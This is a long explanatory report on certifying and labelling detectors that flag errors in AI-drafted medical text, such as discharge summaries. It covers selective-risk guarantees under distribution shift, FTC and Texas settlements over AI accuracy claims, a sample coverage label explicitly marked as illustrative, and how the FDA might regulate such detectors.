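In a right-or-wrong version with 1,000 outputs, 240 are wrong. Withholding 156 of them leaves 84 errors among 844 released outputs, just under 10%. Withholding only 140 is not enough to reach 10%, because the 100 remaining errors are 11.6% of the 860 released outputs.

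Real detectors withhold more than the floor because they also flag some correct outputs. A detector with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 168 of the 240 errors and 76 correct outputs. Withholding these flagged outputs, 24.4% of the total, would bring the selective risk to 9.5%, which meets the 10% target.

The floor is most useful for ruling out hopeless projects early. On one set of search-engine questions, Kotte's models had an average risk of 80%, so any method aiming for a risk of 10% would have to withhold at least 78% of the answers. A team can estimate the floor by labelling a sample before it builds a detector, although with 1,000 labels the estimate could be about four percentage points too high.

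In the citation example, with a 6% base rate and a 2% target, the floor is 4.1%, but the hypothetical detector withheld 25%. When the generator is fairly accurate, most of the withholding comes from the detector's mistakes and the limited calibration data, so a better detector or more labels would reduce it.

### Moving a threshold to new data

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, going from news articles to social media posts, from news to Wikipedia, and from trivia to search-engine questions. Using several models for each pair gave 16 tests, all with a 10% target.

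With the fixed thresholds, risk exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 tests, and in the other two almost nothing was released. The tests were severe, because the models' average risk on the new data was between 0.40 and 0.84. A hospital that adopts a new summary template would probably see a smaller change, but the tests still show that a certificate from one kind of text can be worthless on another.

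Kotte then tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome, and it also failed in 14 tests. This result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general, because the rule as written in the paper makes the system more lenient after a mistake. Releasing an error lowers the score that later outputs need for release.

A third method, a monitor that receives feedback on whether each output was right, including the withheld ones, never exceeded the target, but it did so by withholding essentially every output in all 16 tests. The abstention floor required withholding only 33% to 83%, so uninformative scores and the monitor's cautious bound must account for the additional withholding.

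The monitor was more useful on easier problems. On the field-extraction task, it released 65% of one model's outputs, and none of those contained errors. When the target error rate was relaxed to 40%, it released 56% of another model's outputs on the transfer from news to social media and stayed within the limit. Few hospitals would accept a 40% error rate, but this test shows that the monitor can work on shifted data without withholding every output.

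### Learning only from released outputs

Many systems find out whether an output was right only if they release it. Kotte proves that no such system can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary shift unless it releases nothing. In the proof, an adversary controls the incoming cases. The system must decide whether to release an output before it learns whether the output is right, so the adversary can make the first released output wrong. The error rate among released outputs is then 100%, which is above any target.

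The argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on outcomes being missing. A monitor with a label for every earlier output still has to release its first output before that output is labeled, so the same adversary defeats it. Kotte's guarantee for the full-information monitor uses an easier standard, limiting the average risk of all past outputs that scored above a threshold, whether or not the system released them. Seeing every outcome therefore doesn't protect against a sudden change, but it does let the monitor measure how reliable a group of outputs is before releasing any of them.

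*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what can go wrong without this information. In its example, a model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on the accepted cases alone pushes the model to its most extreme setting, because the data include no rejected cases that could show it is wrong. The paper lists healthcare, lending and criminal justice as areas with this problem.

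A hospital using an error detector has nearly the opposite gap. Pharmacists check the flagged lines, but the certificate applies to the released ones, so the hospital would still need the random audits described in the previous section.

### Promising a minimum answer coverage

A system can easily meet a limit on errors alone by releasing almost nothing, as Kotte's monitor did. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a guarantee that rules this out by requiring that at most a share α of released answers are wrong and that the system releases at least a share β of all answers. Their procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both conditions or refuses to certify one.

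Suppose the labelled data come from an old hospital, and a new hospital has only unlabelled data. At the old hospital, 80% of the lines come from medical wards and 20% from surgical wards, while the new hospital has half of each. The detector releases 90% of medical lines, of which 1% are wrong, and 60% of surgical lines, of which 3% are wrong.

| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Answer coverage | 84% | 75% |
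| Selective risk | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The new hospital can measure its answer coverage without labels, by running the detector on its own drafts and counting how many it would release. Measuring selective risk requires knowing which lines are wrong, and only the old hospital has those labels. The method therefore reweights the old hospital's labelled lines to match the new hospital's mix, giving each surgical line more weight and each medical line less. This works only if a given kind of line is equally likely to be wrong at both hospitals. A new generator or a different record format could easily break that assumption.

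The amount of data needed depends on how close the promised coverage is to the highest coverage achievable at the target error rate. If that maximum is 70%, promising 60% leaves a margin of ten points, and promising 65% leaves five. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the amount of both labelled and unlabelled data needed.

Not knowing the weights also makes certification harder. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that if only an upper limit on the weights is known, no method can reliably certify every achievable promise, however much data it has. Their practical method requires groups fixed in advance, such as wards, and assumes that every line within a group has the same weight. In one simulation it needed about 1,050,000 samples to certify every time, compared with about 16,000 for a method given the exact weights, though other differences between the methods account for some of that gap.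 Across 1,024 simulated settings, the practical method certified eight and the method given the weights certified 583, and neither certified a false promise.

The test on real data used questions about Wikipedia passages as the old site and questions about news articles as the new one. The researchers required an error rate of at most 10% and coverage of at least 60%. The procedure did not certify the detector in any of the 2,000 runs, 1,000 with each of two language models.

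The labels for the news questions suggest that refusing was correct. At a 10% error rate, the estimated maximum coverage was 5.0% for Llama-3-8B and 20.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even at a 20% error rate, the better model reached only 52.5%. A simpler method without the safety margins reported success in 99.9% of the Llama runs, but 27.8% of the answers it released were wrong.

The test includes no successful certification on real data, so it provides no evidence that the method would approve a detector that was good enough. A new hospital that can label its own drafts can more simply calibrate on them directly, without the weights.

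### Do the assumptions hold in clinics?

The main argument for certificates is that they assume little about the detector. The calibration procedure needs only a score for each output and a label for each calibration output, so it works for a probe, a second model acting as a judge, or a closed commercial product. It also fails explicitly when the data cannot support the target, whereas a vendor can report an AUROC without naming one.

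Two recent systems apply these methods to medical text. *CARE* (2026) adds a calibrated layer to AI-written medical summaries. It flags individual sentences that may be hallucinated, which preserves drafts that a system judging whole documents would discard. It also flags possible omissions, based on how important the information is and how well the summary covers it, which would help with a drug missing from a discharge summary. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes ProbeGuard, which decides when to withhold a medical answer that models have agreed on after several rounds of discussion. The user sets the acceptable selective risk, and ProbeGuard bases its decision on the record of how the models reached agreement.

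Clinical data rarely stay the same, which limits what a guarantee can promise. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics, and its guarantee failed on images from two others. The guarantee also failed when only the proportion of tumour images changed. The citation detector has the same weakness. If the base rate of wrong citations doubled to 12% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the selective risk at the certified threshold would rise from 1.2% to 2.5%, above the 2% target.

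The failures can be extreme. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets were supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time. On hospital records from a different source, they included it only 22–25% of the time. According to the study, such a collapse usefully warns the operator that the model is outside its valid range. That is true, but the operator can see the collapse only after someone has established the right answers for the new patients.

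A certificate can also fail even when the site stays the same, if related cases are counted as independent. In *PathoSafe*, a study of microscope images, a certificate calculated with every cell as a separate case held in only 20% of tests that kept each slide's cells together. Medication lines from the same patient are also related, so calibration should count patients rather than lines.

Recalibration is the most practical way to handle a change of site. When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated their classifier on 1,000 images from the new clinics, the guarantee held again. They warn that doing this for every site could be burdensome, and a hospital would have to repeat it after each change that affects the errors or the scores. A vendor's certificate from another hospital can still help a hospital decide which detector to try, but the threshold should come from the hospital's own labelled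 drafts.

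## How should a detector's coverage be reported?

A detector's label should give its sensitivity for each type of error, the errors it cannot catch, and the share of unflagged outputs that are still wrong. A single accuracy figure can hide all three. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, so when errors are rare it mostly measures how often a detector leaves correct outputs unflagged. Suppose 3% of medication lines are wrong. A detector that catches 70% of the wrong lines and flags 10% of the correct ones is 89% accurate, while one that never flags anything is 97% accurate.

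US authorities have acted against Workado and Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for their AI products. Neither company sold an error detector, but the same mistakes could easily appear on a detector's label.

### A 98% claim based on the wrong text

Workado sold a tool that marks sentences likely to be AI-written. It claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other models. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that figure came from students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado relied on their result for academic text and did not test the tool on the marketing copy and other plain-language text that its customers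 typically submitted.

The students' results on non-academic text were much worse. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The FTC itself then confused the two figures in its April 2025 press release. It called 53% the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the tool's sensitivity. A coin that flagged 53% of AI-written text would also flag 53% of human text. The tool flagged only about 4% of human text, if the non-academic test was half human and half AI-written and both figures come from it. The FTC does not give the mix, so this is only an estimate.

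Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* is dated 21 August 2025 and lasts 20 years. It bars the company from making claims about how well its AI-content detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test protocols and data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and the table of right and wrong decisions. It must also notify subscribers by email and send the FTC compliance reports. The order requires no payment, but each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

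The order gives customers no right to see the evidence. The FTC's notice about the proposed settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include that duty, although one clause still refers to a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its tools' efficacy. The FTC declined both requests.

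### A rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in a press release and called its metrics "likely inaccurate". The press release includes no tested rate to compare with the advertised one. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024).

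The advertised rate means little unless readers know what counts as a severe error and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or something else. It would also be very hard to verify. If the unit is a summary, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. That would take 5,000 hours at one minute each. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough for this test, but someone would still have to check about 300,000 of them against patients' records.

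The settlement addresses the missing definitions by requiring Pieces, for five years, to disclose what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the figure. The company can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers the product's intended purpose, its known limitations, the type of data or models behind it, and the misuses that make errors more likely. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that the settlement involved no payment.

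Neither settlement sets a minimum accuracy. A vendor could comply with both while selling a detector that misses half of all errors, if it had good evidence for that figure and stated it clearly.

### A sample label

The label below is for the discharge-summary detector. All of its figures and test details are invented for illustration.

| Item | Sample entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flags medication lines that conflict with the medication record in AI-drafted discharge summaries for adults, so that a pharmacist can check them before the summary goes out |
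| Generator | GPT-4o, release 2024-11-20 |
| Detector | Version 1.2, a linear probe on an open observer model at 16-bit precision; threshold 0.62, fixed before the test |
| Test | 20,100 consecutive lines from hospitals A and B, 1 March to 31 May 2026; two pharmacists checked every line without seeing the flags |
| Lines it could not score | 100, all sent to a pharmacist |
| Base rate | 600 errors in 20,000 scored lines (3%) |
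| Specificity | 90% (17,460 of 19,400 correct lines) |
| Answer coverage | 88% (17,649 of 20,100 lines had a score and no flag) |
| Residual error rate | 1.1% (189 of 17,649 unflagged lines); 95% interval 0.9–1.2% |
| Errors not covered | Drugs missing from the draft (90 in the test); mistakes in the medication record itself; wrong allergies or appointments |
| Not tested | Patients under 18; summaries in languages other than English |
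| Claim is void if | The hospital uses the detector for another task or error type, or a different model supplies the activations |
| Claim lapses until a retest if | The generator, observer version, precision, input template, patient group or base rate changes |

The second half of the label gives sensitivity for each error type and subgroup.

| Group | Errors in test | Caught | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
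|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 60 | 54 | 90% (80–95%) |
| Wrong dose | 240 | 180 | 75% (69–80%) |
| Wrong frequency | 180 | 117 | 65% (58–72%) |
| Wrong status, such as a stopped drug listed as current | 120 | 60 | 50% (41–59%) |
| Errors of any type that could cause serious harm | 60 | 42 | 70% (57–80%) |
| Hospital A | 300 | 216 | 72% (67–77%) |
| Hospital B | 300 | 195 | 65% (59–70%) |
| Dialysis patients | 12 | 6 | 50% (25–75%) |

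Overall the detector caught 411 of 600 errors, or 68.5%, but a pharmacist also needs to know that it misses half of the status errors. The dialysis row has too few errors to support any claim, but it belongs on the label because a buyer might otherwise assume that the overall figure applies to those patients. The intervals treat every error as independent, so a real label should widen them to allow for errors from the same patient.

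The label should also give the number of missing drugs, because listing omissions as "not covered" doesn't alone show how large the gap is. Counting the 90 omissions as misses would lower overall sensitivity from 68.5% to 59.6%.

The residual error rate is per line, so if errors are independent, about one in ten summaries with ten unflagged lines still contains a wrong one. The rate also belongs to the two test hospitals. Another hospital can estimate its own:

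residual error rate = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

Here b is the hospital's base rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. If the base rate were 6% instead of 3%, the residual error rate would be about 2.2%, assuming the detector works as well at the new hospital and the mix of error types is similar.

### Existing disclosure formats

The closest existing format is the example model card in the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. A model card is a short, structured summary of what a model is for and how well it works. The FDA's example has entries for the device version, intended use, accuracy with 95% intervals, known failure modes, and patient groups that are scarce in the data. The FDA does not require manufacturers to use one.

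The agency also filled in a card for a fictional program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The card gives a negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, of 95.4%. The other 4.6% of patients with a negative result have the disease, and this figure is the equivalent of a residual error rate. The FDA also gives the results as counts. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the program finds 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 healthy people. The medication label could likewise state that, of 1,000 lines, 30 are wrong, and that the detector catches about 21 of those and wrongly flags 97 correct lines.

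The fictional card covers a single disease, so it has no breakdown by error type. It also has no entry for a generator, but it lists four compatible heart recorders, and the FDA's example summary gives the program's sensitivity with each one. A detector's label could similarly report separate results for each generator version that the vendor supports.

The row for lines the detector could not score follows another FDA recommendation. Some products reject low-quality inputs before analysing them. If those inputs are the hard cases, skipping them raises the product's accuracy. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the product rejected and recalculating the results as if it had got all of them wrong. If all 100 unscored lines on the sample label contained errors and counted as misses, sensitivity would be 58.7%.

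US rules for health record software already require some disclosure. ONC (2024), the federal health IT office, added requirements for decision support tools to its certification rules. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of certified software must provide "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply as part of it. These include the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Users must be able to open a plain-language description of these attributes from within the software.

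The definition of a predictive tool is broad. It covers models that learn from training data and support decisions by producing a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", as quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A medication detector that Epic supplied with its certified records software would probably qualify, but one that a hospital built for itself probably would not.

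These requirements may not last, because the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed removing them entirely in a rule called HTI-5. Mondaq's *HTI-5 The Great Health IT Deregulation* gives 27 February 2026 as the end of the comment period. The removal would take effect when the office publishes a final rule, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. In August 2026 the office's page, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, still listed HTI-5 as a proposed rule, so the requirements were apparently still in effect then.

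The EU requires similar information in the instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. The Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions to cover its performance and residual risks. These rules apply to a detector only if it counts as a high-risk system or a medical device, and neither law specifically requires reporting sensitivity by error type.

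### Objections to full disclosure

Vendors could object that a detailed label reveals trade secrets, invites gaming or encourages false comparisons. How jurors might react to a published miss rate is a separate concern.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold most of the label. Test results do not reveal the probe's weights or training examples, and a competitor learns little from knowing that the probe catches half of status errors. A vendor has a better case for keeping its training methods or its choice of observer model private. The Pieces settlement offers a workable compromise, since an independent auditor can examine details that the vendor doesn't want to publish. But the vendor should still publish the test results, because a hospital can't plan its checks around an auditor's statement that the claims are sound.

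Gaming is a bigger problem for AI-text detectors than for error detectors. Workado's own site advertised a paid version that could rewrite AI text to make it undetectable, and a list of the detector's blind spots would help people do that. Nobody writing a discharge summary wants a wrong dose to go unnoticed, so publishing an error detector's blind spots mainly helps the pharmacist. With error detectors, the vendor is more likely to game the results, for example by defining errors narrowly or choosing a hospital with tidy records. Reporting counts, definitions and named test sites makes this easier to spot. Vendors should publish results but keep the test lines private, to protect patients and stop developers from training on them.

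The strongest of these objections is that coverage labels may not be comparable. Pieces argued that no industry-wide system exists for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. Without such a system, two vendors can mean different things by "severe". Wrong drugs, doses and frequencies are easier to define consistently because a pharmacist can check them against the record. Even then, a buyer can't tell which detector is better by comparing labels from different hospitals, since one hospital's errors may be harder to catch. The buyer would have to run both detectors on the same drafts.

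ASTP/ONC has a different reason for dropping model cards. It cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Clinicians may rarely read these documents during a shift, but the main readers of a detector's label would be the people who choose the product and decide what pharmacists still have to check by hand. They could reduce the label to one line on the pharmacist's screen, such as "This tool cannot detect missing drugs."

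## What would a medical device regulator ask for?

A regulator would start with the maker's statement of what the detector is for, because intended use largely determines whether device rules apply. If they do, the FDA would probably want accuracy figures for the detector alone and evidence that pharmacists catch more errors with it than without it. A maker with enough labelled drafts could produce the accuracy figures today. The evidence about pharmacists would be harder to produce, because none of the probe studies described so far measured what people do with the flags.

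### Is a detector a medical device?

The FDA can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A company could sell a medication detector on its own, build it into a product that the FDA already regulates, or add it to documentation software that the FDA does not regulate.

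A built-in detector would probably not get its own review. Suppose an app that recommends insulin doses uses a detector to check its messages. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), describes evaluating the final product as users receive it, not the language model or any "other isolated subcomponent". The detector would then be one of the app's safety measures, and the manufacturer would have to show that the whole product works.

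Documentation software might avoid device rules altogether, because the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The FDA has treated some functions that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, but its view of the full range of such tools is unclear, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Epic's drafting tool might qualify for the exclusion, but a detector has a weaker case because its purpose is to stop a patient from getting the wrong drug.

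The same law excludes some clinical decision support software, if it meets four conditions:

- it does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

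The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January. The medication detector should easily satisfy the rule on images and signals. Activations are loosely patterns, but they come from a language model processing text, not from a measurement of the patient's body. The detector also works on ordinary medical information and sends its flags to a pharmacist.

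The FDA now plans to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This matters for error detectors because a flag such as "check this dose" offers no alternatives, which might once have counted against it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software that explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate is probably outside device regulation, while software that "obscures its logic" should expect oversight. A probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers that a pharmacist can't interpret. The maker could partly solve this by showing the flagged line beside the matching entry in the medication record. If the draft lists aspirin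 325 mg and the record lists 81 mg, the pharmacist can judge the conflict without knowing how the probe found it.

This solution doesn't cover unflagged lines. If a pharmacist skips nine lines because the detector flagged only the tenth, there is no basis to review for the other nine. The same software could therefore fall outside device rules when the pharmacist checks every line, but inside them when the maker sells it as a way to check fewer. That distinction is hard to maintain because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software, which the law firm Cooley discusses in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Even if the maker instructs pharmacists to check every line, busy ones may stop doing so.

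### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Makers of all three must report adverse events, register with the agency and run a quality management system. Most AI devices so far are in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service, and their makers have three possible routes to market:

- **510(k)**: the maker shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
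- **De Novo**: the FDA classifies a new type of device with low or moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval**: the maker of a high-risk device submits clinical evidence that it is safe and effective.

The maker of an AI device can cite a device without AI as its predicate if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance. But no activation-based error detector appears to have FDA authorisation, so a medication detector has no obvious predicate, and its maker would probably have to use the De Novo route. If the FDA granted the request, makers of later detectors with the same intended use could cite the first one as their predicate.

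A regulator seems unlikely to require premarket approval for a detector that only highlights lines. That requirement becomes more plausible if the software corrects doses and sends the summary without review.

### The precedent of computer-aided detection

The closest precedent is software that marks suspicious areas on medical images for a clinician to look at again. The FDA's regulations call this a medical image analyzer, in section 892.2070, and include tools for breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay. In 2020 the agency moved these tools from Class III to Class II and set special controls, which are requirements for one particular type of device. The maker must:

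- describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its limitations;
- specify the test methods and datasets in advance;
- show that clinicians perform better with the software, in the intended patients;
- test enough cases from important subgroups to report a confidence interval for each;
- state on the label how clinicians should use the marks, what training they need and when the software may fail.

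Most of this would suit a medication detector if "drafts" replaced "images". The hardest requirement to meet is showing that clinicians perform better with the device, and accuracy figures for the detector can't replace that evidence. Suppose a pharmacist working alone catches 80 of 100 wrong lines, and the detector flags 70 of the 100, whether or not the pharmacist would have caught them. If the pharmacist confirms all 70 and reads the other lines as carefully as before, they catch 80% of the remaining 30, for a total of 94. If they start skimming unflagged lines and catch only 30% of the errors there, the total is 79, slightly worse than working alone, even though the detector's sensitivity hasn't changed.

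A study could measure this by having some pharmacists check drafts with flags and others check them without. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 200 errors in each group, or roughly 6,700 lines per group at a 3% base rate. It would need more lines if errors cluster by patient. It could need fewer if the same pharmacists check the same drafts both ways, with a long enough gap to forget them.

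In 2021, the FDA relied on this kind of evidence to authorise GI Genius, software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, through the De Novo route. In the trial analysis behind the decision, doctors found laboratory-confirmed adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients examined with the software and 42.0% of those examined without it.

The image analyzer rule covers only software that does not replace a radiologist's review, so the precedent does not extend to a detector that lets pharmacists skip lines. The Congressional Research Service notes that an exemption from the 510(k) requirement had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device, so the rule could also become less demanding for makers.

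### The January 2025 draft guidance

The most detailed recommendations for AI devices in general are in the draft guidance whose model card the previous section described. For performance validation, the FDA recommends test data independent of the development data, methods and success criteria set in advance, and results with confidence intervals for relevant subgroups. When a person acts on the output, it also recommends considering how well the person and the software perform together. The guidance also covers risk assessment, data management, usability and cybersecurity.

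The FDA asks makers to consider meeting with it early when they use novel methods to validate a device. This would be sensible for a detector, because the maker and the agency could agree on what counts as an error and how to treat omissions before anyone pays pharmacists to label 20,000 lines.

There is no sign that the FDA has finalised this guidance. The Congressional Research Service briefing of June 2026 mentions final guidance on planned software changes and on cybersecurity, but no final version of this document. The American Medical Association (AMA) had urged the agency to finalise it, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Even a final version would contain only recommendations.

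On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reports in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI shows what the agency might ask for later, but it is not guidance. The FDA says the paper does not state what evidence the agency expects in future applications or address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches described. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For AI devices more broadly, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and key guidance years later.

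The paper may not cover a standalone probe. The FDA defines generative AI as models that produce "derived synthetic content", such as text or images, but a linear probe produces only a score. A second language model that reads the draft and writes objections to it would fit the definition better. The paper would clearly be relevant when a manufacturer sells a generator and its detector together as one device.

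The FDA's main reason for wanting a new approach also applies less to a narrow detector. Eglovitch quotes the agency as saying that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing on a representative sample. A medication detector either flags a line or does not, and pharmacists can label a representative sample of lines.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels. The table applies these levels to possible versions of the medication detector. The examples do not come from the FDA.

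| Activity level | What the detector would do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Display an error score beside each line |
| Action-directing information | Tell the pharmacist to correct a highlighted dose before discharge |
| Action with professional supervision | Prepare a corrected summary and send it once a pharmacist approves |
| Fully autonomous action | Correct the dose and send the summary |

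The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical AI to market, the FDA gives suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as an example of low risk and advice on adjusting basal insulin as an example of high risk, even though both are only information. So even a simple highlighting tool could rank high on this axis if it might miss an insulin error.

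The user's ability to check an output also matters. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA notes that information that doesn't tell users what to do can still carry significant risk if they can't tell whether it is correct. An unflagged line is an example, because the pharmacist can verify it only by doing the check that the detector was supposed to spare them.

The grid does not determine whether software is a device or which class it belongs to. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

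The FDA would first benchmark the device outside the clinic, using the version that users will receive. Strong results for GPT-4o alone would count for little, because prompts, retrieved documents and the user interface all affect the final output. Innolitics lists ten elements that the agency might test, grouped under safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and, for software that carries out multi-step tasks, agentic skills.

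One safety element combines calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the software is right, and deferral means handing a case to a clinician when the software is unsure. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. A detector could help a generator meet this requirement by withholding doubtful lines, but the maker would have to show that high scores mark the lines most likely to be wrong. The maker would also have to keep the detector from withholding too much, since the FDA would count excessive escalation as harmful under a related element.

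Other elements include weight- and kidney-based dosing, unit conversions, repeated runs, and results for different patient groups. Public test sets may not be enough for these, because they may have leaked into a model's training data or become too easy, and they may not represent real patients. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA also asks whether outside organisations could keep test data secret from developers. A hidden set of discharge summaries with the errors marked would let regulators compare two detectors on the same errors, which they cannot do from the detectors' product labels alone.

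**Clinical confirmation.** The FDA then describes five ways to check that the device works in practice, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation tests the device on past cases. A maker could run the detector on last year's drafts.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs during normal work but staff never see its output.
3. Trained actors can play patients in standardised encounters, which would be of little use for checking medication lines.
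4. Clinicians can review the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
5. A prospective study follows the device in real use and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA says it might not need a prospective study in every case. For a detector, retrospective and shadow tests can measure sensitivity and false alarms under realistic conditions, but neither can show whether pharmacists start skimming unflagged lines. Comparing pharmacists working with and without flags can show this, using either past or live drafts. The agency acknowledges that the right unit of analysis may be the human and the AI together, and asks whether their performance should sometimes be compared with care without the device.

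Lenz, a device regulation expert, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. She thinks the more serious gap is that the FDA does not discuss how to derive acceptance criteria for generative devices. The same gap affects detectors. The paper gives no basis for deciding whether catching 70% of wrong doses is enough, or whether the required rate should differ between insulin and vitamin tablets.

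The experts who decide whether an output is right would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that these expectations would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". An OpenAI model would therefore be a poor choice to judge drafts from GPT-4o.

Innolitics sees this as a way to save labour, because people would label 1,000 reports to train a judge instead of labelling all 10,000. In its 2024 proposal, experts audited the judge, with a target acceptance rate above 95%. That may be too low when errors are rare. If 3% of medication lines are wrong, a judge that mislabels 5% of the correct lines would flag more correct lines than there are real errors. A language model could help find possible errors for a pharmacist to review, but independence alone wouldn't make its labels accurate enough for a reference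 standard.

**Master files.** The developer of a general-purpose model could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential master file on the model's design, training data, known failures in health care and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their devices are safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

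Such a file would help a detector's maker explain which generator it tested, but it would not give the maker access to the generator's activations, because the information goes to the FDA. The FDA notes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A probe on an open observer model would not need access to the generator's activations.

Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA also asks how to evaluate any supervisory agents that monitor generative devices. Of the paper's questions, this one comes closest to addressing error detectors.

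### What doctors, companies and patients want

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One major disagreement is over how much weight to give human review.

Health care provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

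The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, wants the risk assessment to take account of any qualified human reviewer between the output and the clinical decision (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). For a detector, that would mean a lower risk rating when a pharmacist checks the draft. This is reasonable if the pharmacist does check, but it makes the maker's case depend on someone else's work. Evidence on how pharmacists perform with the detector would show whether the lower rating is justified.

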